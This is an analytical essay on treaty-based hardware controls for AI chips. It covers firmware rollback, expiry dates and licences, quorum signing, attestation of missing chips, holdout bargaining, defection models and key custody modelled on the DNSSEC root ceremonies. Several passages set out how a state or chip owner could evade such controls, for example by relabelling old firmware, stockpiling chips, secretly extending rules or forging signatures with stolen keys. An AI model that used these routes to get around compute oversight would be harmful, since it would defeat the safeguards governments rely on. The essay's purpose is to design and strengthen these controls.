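If version 8 turns out to block harmless scientific work, the parties may want version 7 back, but their chips now reject it. The parties can relabel the old code as version 9, add new dates and the hash of version 8, and sign it again. Chips will accept it because its version number is higher, even though the code is old. The same method would work under Uptane, which requires only that an image's release counter doesn't fall.

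Reissuing the old code takes a full quorum, and a state that benefits from the fault could refuse to sign. If the states signed the old code in advance as a spare version 9, any owner who got hold of it could use it to escape version 8 on the day the new rules took effect. If version 8 closed any security holes, the old code would reopen them, and repairing version 8 would be safer. Either way, the program that installs updates has to be separate from the ruleset, or a fault in version 8 might prevent chips from accepting version 9.

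### Expiry dates, clocks and licences

A version counter can't stop a chip from running old rules if the new ones never reach it. The Update Framework's *Security* page recommends that trust expire unless someone renews it. For AI chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest a lifetime of about three months for each update, and perhaps one month at first, while engineers are still finding bugs. A chip locks down if its rules expire before it installs new ones.

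Rules should expire on a fixed calendar date. If they expired 90 days after being installed on each chip, an owner could keep spare chips in storage, install the old rules on them the day before the new ones took effect, and use those chips under the old rules for the next 90 days.

To enforce a date, the chip needs a clock that its owner can't set back. An onboard clock needs a battery when the chip has no other power, and if the battery dies, the chip has to get the time from somewhere else. It can send a fresh random number to a time service, which signs that number together with the current time. The random number stops the owner from recording a signed time in March and playing it back in June. If each of five approving states ran such a service, the chip could use the middle of the five answers, and two dishonest states couldn't push the result outside the range of the three honest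 answers.

Uptane requires a secure source of time but lets manufacturers choose it. The Update Framework's specification still lists devices with wrong clocks as an open question.

Petrie and Aarne also mention a cycle counter, which measures how long a chip has been running instead of the date. An owner gains nothing by slowing the chip down, because the chip does less work as the counter slows. But the counter stops when the chip is off, so an owner could turn the chip off to save running time under the old rules and use it after everyone else has switched. Petrie and Aarne suggest that usage reports might reduce this risk.

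The parties could also require a licence, a short signed message that lets a chip run for a limited time. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each licence includes a minimum ruleset version, and the guarantee processor stops the chip if its ruleset is older. The approvers could keep three-month rulesets but issue licences every week. Once they had agreed on version 8, they could require it in the next licence.

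The Update Framework (TUF) uses something similar against withheld updates. An automated process frequently signs a small file that points to the latest list of software, and a device that receives only an expired copy reports a possible attack. The signing key has to stay online, but a thief who steals it can't use it to sign new software. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from Sigstore, a project that helps developers sign open-source software, calls these regular signatures by far the most controversial part of the framework because they address a narrow threat. Under a treaty the threat is much broader, since any chip owner who dislikes a new rule has a reason to block it.

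The main weakness of licences is the power they give to whoever signs them. If one state signed the weekly licences, it could shut down every chip within about a week by not signing. If each licence needed the full quorum, governments would have to use their most closely guarded keys every week. A separate, less protected licence key would be more convenient, but anyone who stole it could keep chips on old rules, so the ruleset still needs its own expiry date to limit how long that could last.

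### What a state gains by waiting

Stopping rollback gives states a reason to delay. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could wait until the others had installed a new ruleset, and would then be the only one able to break the new rules.

Suppose the approvers sign version 8 on day 0, when version 7 still has 90 days left. State A installs version 8 immediately, which lowers its cap on training runs to 10^25 operations. State B waits until version 7 expires on day 90. If B has a cluster that can perform 10^26 operations in those 90 days, it can complete a training run ten times as large as any A is allowed to start.

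A shared start date reduces this advantage. If version 8 takes effect on day 30, A can install it early but keep using the old cap until then, so B is ahead for only 60 days. With a start date of day 90, B gains nothing by waiting.

| Days left on version 7 when the parties sign version 8 | Start date of version 8 | How long B alone can use the old cap | When the last chip has to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
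| 90 | Day 0 | 90 days | Day 90 |
| 90 | Day 30 | 60 days | Day 90 |
| 90 | Day 90 | No time | Day 90 |
| 30 | Day 0 | 30 days | Day 30 |
| 30 | Day 30 | No time | Day 30 |
| 7 | Day 7 | No time | Day 7 |

A later start date makes A wait without making B switch any sooner. If the parties chose day 90 for a rule meant to address an urgent danger, every chip in the world could keep doing what the rule forbids for three months. The parties would also have time to rush through one last large run.

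With shorter lifetimes, B would switch sooner. With seven days left, B's cluster could perform only about 8 × 10^24 operations before version 7 expired, which is less than the new cap allows anyway. But a run that B had started 83 days earlier would still finish before the expiry, so the parties would have to decide how the new rules apply to runs already under way.

Short licence lifetimes cause the most trouble at air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks. Scher and Thiergart note that licences can arrive on a physical drive. Someone has to bring in a drive about four times a year with 90-day licences and 52 times with weekly ones, and each drive could carry malware. A late delivery would also stop the whole site. The parties could issue 30-day licences every ten days, which would leave 20 days to spare, but a state could then delay a new rule for up to 30 days. Every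 renewal that needs a quorum also gives approvers another chance to refuse.

Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. A site could then receive licences continuously without any risk of its secrets leaving by the same route. But a chip behind a data diode can't send out a random number to check the time, so it would have to rely on its own clock to detect an owner holding back every incoming message for a month. It also couldn't report which version it was running, except through another channel such as an inspector's visit.

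### When approvers sign two rulesets

A chip can't use its counter or clock to detect that a different signed ruleset exists somewhere else. Aarne and Petrie describe how a state could exploit this if extending a ruleset's lifetime took only one or a few signatures. For example, all the approvers might sign the stricter version 8, while one of them also secretly signs an extension for version 7 and uses it in some of its data centres, where the chips can't detect that version 8 exists.

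A higher quorum makes it harder to approve two conflicting files. Under 4-of-5, at least three states would have to sign both. If each state signed separately, anyone who found both files could prove which states had done so.

One possible solution, from Aarne and Petrie, is to keep each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers and records everything it signs. If A's device had signed version 8 as item 41, it would refuse to sign an extension of version 7 for the same dates. Even without this refusal, the numbering would help reveal secret signatures. If A secretly signed item 42, its next public signature would be numbered 43, and its rivals could ask to see item 42.

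An undeclared copy of the key would defeat this, and any backup device would need its own key or set of numbers. Aarne and Petrie say the details need more research.

A public log could make secret signatures useless if chips accepted an update or extension only with proof that it was in the log. A state would then have to publish an extension before using it. Chrome already requires something similar for website certificates. Each log entry contains a hash of the one before it, so changing or deleting an old entry changes every later hash. If the log arranges its hashes in a tree, proving that an entry is in a log of 1,024 takes ten hashes, or 320 bytes with SHA-256.

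However, whoever runs the log could keep two copies and show the one with the secret extension only to chips in a hidden data centre. To prevent this, several parties should sign the latest hash, each after checking that the log still contains everything they approved before. Under a 4-of-5 treaty, if the log also needed only four signatures, the four states that signed a secret update could sign a false log too. If the log needed all five, any state could block an update by refusing to sign the log.

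The parties could use a record that none of them controls. For a different purpose, Petrie and Aarne suggest using a public blockchain to show that data existed by a certain time. But a chip at an air-gapped site would see only the blockchain data that its owner supplied, so it would need a way to check that the data was genuine.

### Asking the chips what they are running

In remote attestation, a chip signs a report of the firmware it is running. Uptane uses similar reports in cars, where each computer signs its identifier, the hash of its installed software, the latest time it can verify, any attack it has detected and a number that changes with every report. The manufacturer's server compares the reports with its inventory and should reject any it has seen before. In a treaty system, the inspecting states could choose the changing number at random, so an owner couldn't prepare reports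 in advance. The report from a chip running a secretly extended version 7 would then show version 7.

A report covers only the moment when the chip signs it. Without rollback protection, an owner could install version 8, send in the report and go back to version 7. Anyone who extracted a chip's private key could also forge its reports. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that states will probably be able to get around both built-in security features and separate monitoring devices until research makes substantial progress.

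Chips that don't report are a harder problem. Suppose a state has 100,000 registered chips, and 99,000 report version 8. The state claims the other 1,000 went missing in transit, but they are running version 7 in a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie raise this possibility and say attestation solves only part of the problem. A thousand chips would take 100 times as long as the full 100,000 to do the same training, so they wouldn't help much with a very large run. But Aarne and Petrie think that even a few compromised chips could break rules about adapting or using finished models, and that one might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system.

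Scher and Thiergart propose a registry of who owns each chip, preferably with its location, backed up by random inspections and cameras. Owners would send failed chips to a trusted facility for destruction instead of just reporting them broken. Chips could record when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain the gaps. Chips could also prove roughly where they are, for example by how quickly they respond to servers in known places. Scher and Thiergart consider this more promising than satellite positioning, which is easy to fake, but a chip might need an internet connection to do it.

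Licences that name individual chips would deal with missing chips more directly. Once a state reported a chip lost, the approvers would leave it out of the next round of licences, and it would stop running when its current licence expired. With 30-day licences, the 1,000 chips could run for at most another month, unless the state could sign licences by itself or had tampered with the chips. But the approvers could also switch off a rival's chips by falsely declaring them lost.

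None of this helps with chips that were never registered. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared chips as a separate part of verification, in which states check that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

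## What happens when a party refuses to sign

Suppose the approvers of a treaty can't agree on version 9 of the rules before version 8 expires on 30 June. The treaty has to settle in advance what every chip will do on 1 July. Each state will consider this default when deciding whether to sign version 9, because the default is what it gets by refusing.

### What a chip does when its rules expire

A chip could keep its old rules, fall back on a baseline ruleset that allows only limited work, or lock down completely.

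| Default | Who gains from a deadlock | Effect on civilian services |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old rules | States that like the old rules | None at first, but known flaws stay open |
| Baseline ruleset | States that do little frontier AI development | Small jobs and approved models keep running |
| Lock down | States that depend least on the chips | Services stop |

If the old rules stay in force when a party refuses to sign, a state that likes those rules has no reason to negotiate. It can refuse when another government wants to lower the cap on training runs because of a new danger. Locking the chips instead would remove this advantage, but it would strengthen whichever state could best do without the chips.

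Suppose a lockdown would cost state A $10 billion a week and state B $2 billion. A deal that avoids it saves them a total of $12 billion a week. To split the saving equally, A has to give B money or concessions worth $4 billion a week, which leaves each state $6 billion a week better off than under a lockdown. A state with many chips that predate the treaty would be in B's position. As Aarne and Petrie point out, almost all the world's computing power would be free of the restrictions when the new chips first came into use, so the threat of a lockdown would grow as the old chips wore out.

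The European Union has faced a similar problem with its sanctions on Russia, which lapse unless all 27 member states renew them every six months. In March 2025 Hungary vetoed the renewal three times in one week and tried to get several Russians taken off the list, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU renews sanctions on Russia after being held to ransom* (2025). The member states then agreed unanimously to the renewal. Hungary could bargain this way without wanting the sanctions to end, as long as the other governments feared a lapse more than it did.

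Until 12 December 2025, the EU's freeze on the assets of Russia's central bank had to be renewed by unanimous vote. The EU then switched to a legal basis that requires only a qualified majority, which removed the recurring risk of expiry, according to SIEPS (2025), a Swedish institute for European policy studies. Cook (2025) reports in *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets* that the aim was to stop Hungary and Slovakia from vetoing support for Ukraine. Parties to a chip treaty couldn't change the voting rule this way during a dispute, because a chip accepts only the signatures its program requires. They would have to build in any way around a holdout beforehand.

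### Why designers choose a lockdown

Designers of chip controls often make chips lock when permission to run isn't renewed, because an owner can block an order to stop but can't forge permission to continue. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Each circuit controls an essential function and has an allowance that falls with every operation. When the allowance runs out, the function stops until the circuit receives a new licence.

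The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so a data centre that lost power during a deadlock couldn't restart its chips, even if they'd had plenty of allowance left. Petrie suggests that licences should last long enough, perhaps several days, for operators to restore a broken connection. That would help with a damaged cable, but a dispute between governments could easily last for months. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would never work again.

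A slowdown would be milder than a shutdown. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that cover a set amount of work, after which the chip either shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. But a hospital and an AI developer may use the same kind of chip, and a general slowdown would affect both. Protecting the hospital would require a baseline ruleset that distinguishes between types of work.

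### Letting a smaller group extend the rules

In the basic flexHEG configuration, changing the rules takes every approver's signature, but a smaller group can extend the current version, so one party's refusal to sign doesn't cause an immediate lockdown. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring a majority for an extension, though they also consider letting any single approver grant one.

A lifetime extension is a short signed message that names the current version and gives it a later expiry date. The chip checks the signatures against the lower threshold and changes only the date. If talks on version 9 fail, three of the five approvers could extend version 8 to 30 September, and everyone's chips would keep working under the same rules.

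Suppose an extension needs signatures from e of the n approving states. Any e states can sign one, including a secret one that keeps version 8 running on chips that haven't yet installed an agreed version 9. Any n − e + 1 states can hold everyone's chips hostage by refusing to sign, because only e − 1 possible signers remain. Raising e by one means that a secret extension takes one more state and hostage-taking takes one fewer.

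A group could also do both at once, by signing an extension for its own chips while everyone else's expire. It needs at least e members to sign, and it has to leave fewer than e states outside, or they could sign an extension of their own. For five approvers, this gives:

| Signatures needed (e) | States that can secretly keep old rules alive | States that can block every extension | States that can lock out the rest and keep their own chips running |
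|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | Impossible |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | Impossible |

A simple majority therefore does worst in the last column. The lockout works only if the group can keep its extension from the other states or limit it to its own chips. The treaty could prevent both by having chips reject any extension that doesn't apply to every chip or isn't published in full in a public log. The other states could then install the same extension.

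With three approvers, a majority is only two states. If extending the old rules takes two signatures (e = 2), A and B can block every extension for C while secretly extending the rules for their own chips. They could then demand that C share its technology, and C would know that only its own chips would stop if it refused. If an extension takes three signatures (e = 3), any one state can stop all the chips, including its own. If it takes one (e = 1), no state can stop the others' chips by refusing to sign, but any state can secretly prolong the old rules.

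For so few approvers, requiring only one signature for an extension (e = 1) looks safest if the treaty can deal with secret extensions. Chips could accept an extension only with proof from the log that nobody had approved a newer version, although the states that sign the log could then cheat or block extensions. The treaty could also limit a state acting alone to, for example, one 30-day extension of each version, and require a majority for anything longer.

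Not everyone would want to remove the hostage problem entirely. Aarne and Petrie mention that a group of weaker states could use the threat of expiry to insist on a fairer share of AI's benefits or on stricter safety rules.

### A state that has already escaped

The hardest case is a state that has secretly freed its own chips from the rules. Suppose state A has found a flaw that lets it do this in bulk. The other four states later learn of the flaw and write a fix. The fix is new firmware, so it needs A's signature, and A refuses to sign.

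If the four let version 8 expire, their own chips stop while A's keep running. If they extend it, they avoid this lockdown, but their chips still have to follow rules that no longer bind A. A keeps this advantage because lifting the restrictions on the four's chips would also be a rule change and would need A's signature.

A 4-of-5 quorum would let the other four states pass the repair without A. That would stop anyone else from using the flaw, but it wouldn't restore the rules on chips A had already freed. The four would probably benefit more from being able to lift their own restrictions, which a 4-of-5 quorum would also allow, but every state would have to give up its veto.

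A would take a risk by openly refusing an obvious security repair. The others would become suspicious and might demand inspections or impose sanctions. They might also work out how to use the flaw themselves, which would end both the agreement and A's advantage. A would do better to object to something else in the same update, or to say that its engineers needed more time. The parties could make such excuses less plausible by issuing each repair separately and setting a deadline for technical objections.

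A has a reason to stall even if nobody else knows about the flaw, since any new firmware might happen to fix it. Its rivals couldn't easily tell this stalling from an ordinary policy disagreement.

### When escaping would pay

The two-bloc model that Aarne and Petrie use, which values the agreement at 1 and both defeat and catastrophe at 0, gives a rough idea of when a state would try to escape. U(W) is the value of winning an AI race, and P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides. P(W|D) is the probability that the first side to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Cooperation holds if defecting is worth less than 1:

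U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

If U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1, the first two terms multiply to 1.35, so P(W|D) must be below 1/1.35, or 0.74. The limit depends heavily on the other two values:

| Value of winning, U(W) | Chance of catastrophe, P(doom) | The defector's chance of winning must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

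These inputs are judgements. Aarne and Petrie think U(W) might be from 2 to 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to the amount gained, and close to 1 if they cared little about further gains. They chose 1.5 as a compromise. For P(doom), they started from a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raised the figure to 10% because an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous and could lead to lesser catastrophes, such as a great-power war.

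The paper also gives a threshold for P(doom) above which cooperation would hold whatever the defector's chance of winning, but its formula, P(doom) > 1/U(W), is wrong. Because the chance of winning can't exceed 1, cooperation is guaranteed if U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is at most 1, so P(doom) must be at least 1 − 1/U(W). When U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33%, but the paper's formula gives 67%. The two formulas agree when U(W) is 2, and above that the paper's threshold is too low. When U(W) is 4, the paper's formula gives 25%, but the correct threshold is 75%. At a risk of 30%, a defector with an even chance of winning could expect 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4, which is more than 1, so cooperation isn't guaranteed. The mistake doesn't affect the 0.74 limit, which doesn't depend on this formula.

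In the model, an escape combined with a refusal is so dangerous because it could leave A as the only unrestricted state. If that raised A's chance of winning to 90%, A could expect a payoff of 1.35 × 0.9, or about 1.22, by defecting, and the agreement would hold only if P(doom) were above 26%.

A state leading the AI race might never join the treaty. If it has an 80% chance of winning, it can expect an outcome worth 1.08 times the present balance of power by staying out, so the other side would have to offer concessions worth at least 8% of that balance. Aarne and Petrie recognise that a weaker side might have to make such concessions.

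Governments would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on the defector's chance of winning would fall from 74% to 68%, because a failed attempt would be less bad for the defector.

### Other models of the same choice

The defector's chances may also improve over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. Their AI systems stay the same during the pause, but both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme would advance faster the later it began. In Gan's example, the trailing country could catch up in 12 months if it cheated at the start of the pause, but in only 5.7 months if it waited two years. As the pause goes on, the leading country would have less time to respond, so deterring a breach takes more monitoring. After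 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. The figures are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides some of the national values behind them.

Gan also includes the time a country needs to restart its own programme after discovering a breach. A two-month delay ends cooperation in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. The country needs 6.9 months on top of its restart time and starts with only 12, so any delay of more than about 5.1 months rules out cooperation from the first day. A state that needed the cheater's signature to unlock its chips could easily take longer than that.

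In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow for a catastrophe far worse than losing to a rival and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of one. They find that a moratorium can be in both states' interests if they fear catastrophe enough. But they also describe a case where the leading state prefers to pause while the trailing state keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Aarne and Petrie's model doesn't capture this case because its two blocs are identical.

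*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, the expected harm from a disaster does not affect when a player goes ahead, because waiting does not make the disaster less likely. In Aarne and Petrie's model, by contrast, the risk disappears if both sides hold back. Fear of catastrophe can therefore support an agreement only while each side believes the other is keeping to it.

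### Why the designers lean towards verification

These problems help explain why Aarne and Petrie lean towards agreements in which chips only report what they have done. Under such agreements, the other side can respond at once, so the defector's chance of winning stays closer to 50%. In their example, defecting with a 50% chance of winning is worth only about 0.68.

Verification leaves the chips unrestricted, so both sides could turn all their computing power to forbidden work as soon as the agreement collapsed. Aarne and Petrie expect that this could start an especially fast and dangerous race, although the prospect also gives both sides more reason to avoid a collapse.

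Petrie and colleagues describe a compromise called binding commitments. Each state locks its own chips into a set of rules for a fixed period and can't cancel early, and other states can verify that it has done so. States renew well before their commitments expire. If they renew two months ahead, for example, the others have two months' warning when a state doesn't renew, and they can let their own commitments lapse too.

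With these commitments, a refusal eventually frees the chips instead of locking them. A state that discovered secret cheating would still have to wait for its own commitment to expire. Shorter commitments would reduce that wait but would also give the other side less assurance about the future.

### Computing that nobody can switch off

If a treaty uses enforced rules, a baseline ruleset would limit the damage from a deadlock. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights, because it would permanently guarantee some uses of the chips whatever the approvers did. It could allow any computation on a small enough cluster, along with particular workloads the authorities had approved as safe.

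One possible limit for "small enough" comes from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would exempt clusters equivalent to no more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The paper estimates that such a cluster would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 190 years. Under a baseline ruleset, the guarantee processor would also have to check that the cluster's outside connections were too slow for it to join a larger one.

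Approved workloads would help large public services more. If the authorities approved the most popular AI models in advance, chips that ran only those models could operate under the baseline all the time. Only developers would need current rules or a licence, so a deadlock would halt their research, but most users wouldn't notice. But in a long deadlock, services couldn't switch to a new or corrected model unless the authorities approved it.

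There are several drawbacks:

- Owners could refuse any repair to the baseline itself, which Petrie and Aarne call a major downside.
- A generous baseline would weaken the treaty, while a very strict one would hardly differ from a lockdown. As training methods improved, a cluster that was once harmless could also become dangerous.
- An approval that nobody can withdraw is risky, since people may discover what a model can do only long after its release.
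- If a state could approve its own workloads, it could exempt itself from the treaty.

Aarne and Petrie think a good baseline could make extensions unnecessary and make states more willing to accept being outvoted. But they doubt a major power would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, and expect a baseline to be very hard to build into early chips. The first treaty chips would therefore probably have to rely on extensions to avoid a lockdown.

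### Rules that can only loosen

Under a ratchet, rules can become more permissive but never stricter. The simplest version has no expiry dates or forced updates, so owners install only updates that give them more freedom. A state that refused to sign could delay an improvement but couldn't take away any freedom the others already had.

The treaty would have to begin with strict rules, because it couldn't add restrictions later. It also couldn't make owners install a repair that closed a loophole. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips used for developing AI could be set to send advanced models only to chips that prove they have newer firmware, so owners who wanted those models would have to update. This wouldn't work on a state that trained its own models, which is the kind of state the treaty would most need to restrain.

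A more ambitious approach would let rules become stricter but permanently limit what they could contain. States might be less inclined to refuse an update if they knew it couldn't include, say, a remote kill switch. Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEG depended on such limits. Petrie and colleagues think these limits are probably infeasible for early versions, because engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" in a formal language and then write an unchangeable program to enforce those definitions without mistakes. The states that control the rules might also decline to limit their own power.

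A permanent minimum for the training cap would be easier to enforce, but it wouldn't protect a state from a program written to slow down the type of chip that state uses.

### Emergency changes that lapse

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the head of its technical body immediately change the limits on training runs and cluster sizes if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and each would have a veto, so either could stop a change from lasting beyond 30 days.

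Treaty chips could apply the same principle. Three of five approvers might sign an emergency message that lowered the training cap for 30 days. The guarantee processor would check that the message changed nothing else and lowered the cap only within an agreed range. The old cap would then return automatically, without the chip going back to an earlier version of the rules, so this wouldn't conflict with rollback protection. The treaty would have to limit how often a group could use this power, or three states could hold down a rival's cap by signing a new message every month.

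This would suit a sudden warning about a dangerous kind of training. It would be much less useful for repairing firmware, because the flaw would return when the repair lapsed. A permanent repair is a new program, so it would need every approver's signature.

Engineers could reduce this problem by isolating parts of the firmware from the program that enforces the rules. Repairing the code that handles network messages, for example, might then require fewer signatures. A malicious repair could still break the network connection, but it couldn't rewrite the rules. If the flaw were in the enforcement program, the repair would still need every approver's signature. An emergency message would have no effect on chips that a state had already freed.

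### Treating a refusal as a decision

Some designers see the power to halt AI development as the purpose of the system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving chips a limited budget of operations that the authorities can decline to renew if the risks look too high, which it calls a controllable pause button. Aarne and Petrie think an industry-wide veto would be more feasible if it covered only chips used for research and development, while chips running critical services stayed on a baseline ruleset.

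A halt would set the leading country back most, so a country that was behind might refuse to sign just so it could catch up. The leader would then have more reason to build chips without the restrictions. By Gan's reasoning, a long halt could also become harder to sustain as the parties acquired more computing power.

Scher and colleagues apply the veto to individual training runs instead. Their treaty bans runs above 10^24 operations and requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. If either country's inspectors refuse, the proposed run can't go ahead, but models already in service aren't affected. If the executive council can't agree on a change to the treaty's rules, the existing rules stay in force.

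Chips could enforce a similar arrangement by requiring both countries' signatures on each large run. Either country could then block a particular project, and nobody could use an expiry date to threaten hospitals or businesses. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that international proposals depend on mechanisms, including on-chip metering and enforcement, that don't yet exist at the standard governments would need. States would also have to accept a very low starting limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from before the draft treaty, took about three times as many operations to train as the treaty would allow.

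## Guarding the keys, and what the DNSSEC root ceremonies teach

A state that loses its private key can no longer sign updates, and if another state copies the key, it can sign in the owner's place. Under a 5-of-5 quorum, four states that stole the fifth's key could pass any rules they liked. No AI treaty has had to deal with this problem yet. The best-documented comparison is the domain name system (DNS), which turns website names into the numeric addresses that computers use. Since 2010, trust in the top level of that system has depended on one key at a time, and the people who guard that key publish almost everything about how they do it.

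### Hardware that each state trusts

A private key on an ordinary computer is a file, which malware can copy without leaving a trace. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates the key internally and signs whatever its authorised users send it, so the key never has to leave. The *Root Zone Signing Proposal* (2008) from VeriSign, the American company that maintains the DNS root, describes an HSM that keeps the key on a removable token about the size of a cassette tape. The token does the signing itself, and users can copy the key only in encrypted form, onto another token. A determined attacker might still break into the device, so VeriSign kept its HSMs behind four layers of access checks, including hand and retina scans.

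No state would want to keep its key in a hardware security module (HSM) made by a rival. If the module's random number generator had a hidden flaw, the manufacturer might be able to guess every key the device generated. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, one of which was a random number generator.

The other states have the opposite worry, because a country that builds its own HSM could design it to make secret copies of the key. They would prefer the key to be in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs. A treaty could meet both concerns by giving each state two keys, one in an HSM that it built itself and one in a device that all the parties had examined. Chips would count the state's approval only if both keys had signed. A backdoor in the shared design then wouldn't be enough to forge that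 approval, and the state couldn't use a secret copy of its home-made key to approve an unnumbered update. But the state would lose its vote if either device failed.

### A quorum inside each state

A state can also divide control of its key among its own agencies, either with FROST or with an HSM that requires several people's cards. Suppose a treaty needs signatures from four of five states, and each state gives key shares to three agencies, any two of which can sign. A forger then needs at least eight of the 15 shares, including two from each of four states. Someone who had stolen all the shares in three states and one share in each of the other two would have 11 shares and still couldn't forge an update.

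Splitting a key makes it harder to steal but can also make it harder to use. For a rough comparison, suppose each copy or share has a 10% chance of having been stolen and, separately, a 10% chance of being unavailable on the day of a signing.

| How each state holds its key | Chance that a thief can forge an update | Chance that the parties can't sign one |
|---|---|---|
| One copy in one agency | 0.046% | 8.1% |
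| A full copy in each of three agencies | 2.1% | 0.001% |
| Shares in three agencies, any two can sign | 0.0003% | 0.7% |
| Shares in three agencies, all three must sign | Almost zero | 41% |

The two-of-three split is better than a single copy on both counts. Requiring all three agencies to agree, though, would make the treaty almost unworkable, because with a 5-of-5 quorum among states, any one of 15 agencies could block an update for the whole world. States would therefore have some interest in how their rivals split their keys among agencies, even though it looks like a domestic matter.

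The figures assume that thefts and failures are independent. They wouldn't be if all three agencies used the same model of HSM and somebody found a flaw in it.

### Theft, coercion and loss

Under a 4-of-5 quorum, three states that already agree could use one stolen key to produce the fourth signature. The victim might find out only when an update appeared carrying its signature. If chips accepted only updates from a public log, and each update took effect some weeks after publication, the victim would have time to object before the new rules applied. But it would also need some way to stop the update, because the chips would accept the signature as valid.

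Coercion is harder to detect because the HSM works normally and signs for anyone with the right cards, including an official acting under threat. Spreading the shares over several cities and agencies helps against criminals and foreign agents, but not against the state's own government, which can order every agency to sign. Rivals should therefore treat each state as a single signer, however many officials take part.

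Every backup reduces the risk of losing a key but gives thieves another target. If every state must sign, a state might falsely claim to have lost its key, to block an update without admitting that it objects. The treaty could require evidence, such as the broken HSM, but a state could break one on purpose.

### Getting the right public keys into the chips

In the basic flexHEG configuration, the factory writes the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor during assembly. Anyone who replaced four of the five keys at that point could later sign rules for those chips without stealing any of the approvers' private keys.

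Each state would generate its key pair at home and publish the public key. Its own officials could then bring the hash of that key to the factory and compare it with the hash in the production files. Each state should also sign a random message chosen by the others to prove that it has the matching private key. Without that test, a copying error could leave a state unable to cast its vote, and nobody would notice until the first update.

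Testers can check that each finished chip accepts a harmless file with four genuine signatures and rejects it with three. This confirms that the right keys are there, but it can't rule out a hidden extra key, because only that key's owner can produce a signature to test for it.

To catch hidden changes like this, Aarne and Petrie propose supervising production closely. The factory's machines might be set to make only the agreed design unless a representative of the treaty body authorised another. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, each at a randomly assigned site. Each major bloc would have people in the building. Inspectors would then pick perhaps one finished device in 1,000 for much more thorough tests, and compare detailed images of its circuits with the agreed design.

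At that rate, the chance of picking at least one of 1,000 doctored chips is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. (Aarne and Petrie give the right figure but describe the formula as the chance of picking none.) The chance is below 10% for 100 doctored chips and 0.1% for a single chip, which would be a serious gap if one compromised chip were enough to smuggle out a powerful model. Aarne and Petrie would also assign finished devices to customers at random, so that a cheating state couldn't count on receiving the chips it had doctored.

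They want the whole process to be public, with rewards for anyone who finds a weakness. Secrecy would achieve little because the most likely attackers are the member states, who would know how the oversight worked anyway.

### The chip designer's own key

Petrie and colleagues write that the power to change a chip's rules could belong to anyone from its owner to a quorum of states. But if the chip's designer can still sign firmware for the guarantee processor, the designer could bypass whoever holds that power by replacing the program that counts the approvers' signatures with one that ignores them. The factory would therefore have to leave the designer's key out of the guarantee processor.

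Requiring the designer's signature as well as the quorum's would give a private company a veto. A government able to order the company not to sign could then block updates even if the other approvers had outvoted it.

Designers release new versions of the AI chip's own firmware to fix crashes or improve speed, and governments won't want to review each one. They could leave this firmware to the designer if the guarantee processor used only its own measurements. If it also used data reported by the AI chip, such as a count of operations, it could be set to work only with versions that the designer had proposed and the approvers had put on a signed list.

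Separating these powers may be difficult on commercial chips. Aarne and Petrie note that manufacturers often build security functions tightly into their proprietary systems. Chips already in use also store the designer's public key in permanent memory. Unless the chip has a way to cancel that key, the designer can change its firmware for as long as the chip works. An add-on guarantee processor with its own keys could still control the network connection, but it would have to treat the AI chip as untrusted.

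### What the DNS root key signs

The DNS is a hierarchy. The root zone, a fairly small file at the top, lists who runs each top-level domain, such as .org or .de, and the operators of those domains list the domains below them. DNSSEC, a set of extensions to the DNS, adds signatures to these records so that a computer looking up a name can detect a forged answer.

Two kinds of key protect the root zone. VeriSign uses a zone signing key to sign the zone file. The key signing key, or root key, signs only the list of public keys that belong to the root zone. Software that checks DNSSEC signatures has a copy of the public root key and starts its checks from that key, much as a chip's secure boot starts from the key in its permanent memory.

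IANA, an arm of the non-profit organisation ICANN, looks after the root key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) forbids almost any use of the key other than signing the root zone's key set, and each signature can be valid for at most 21 days. A normal ceremony produces enough signatures for three months, so the key has to come out of storage only four times a year.

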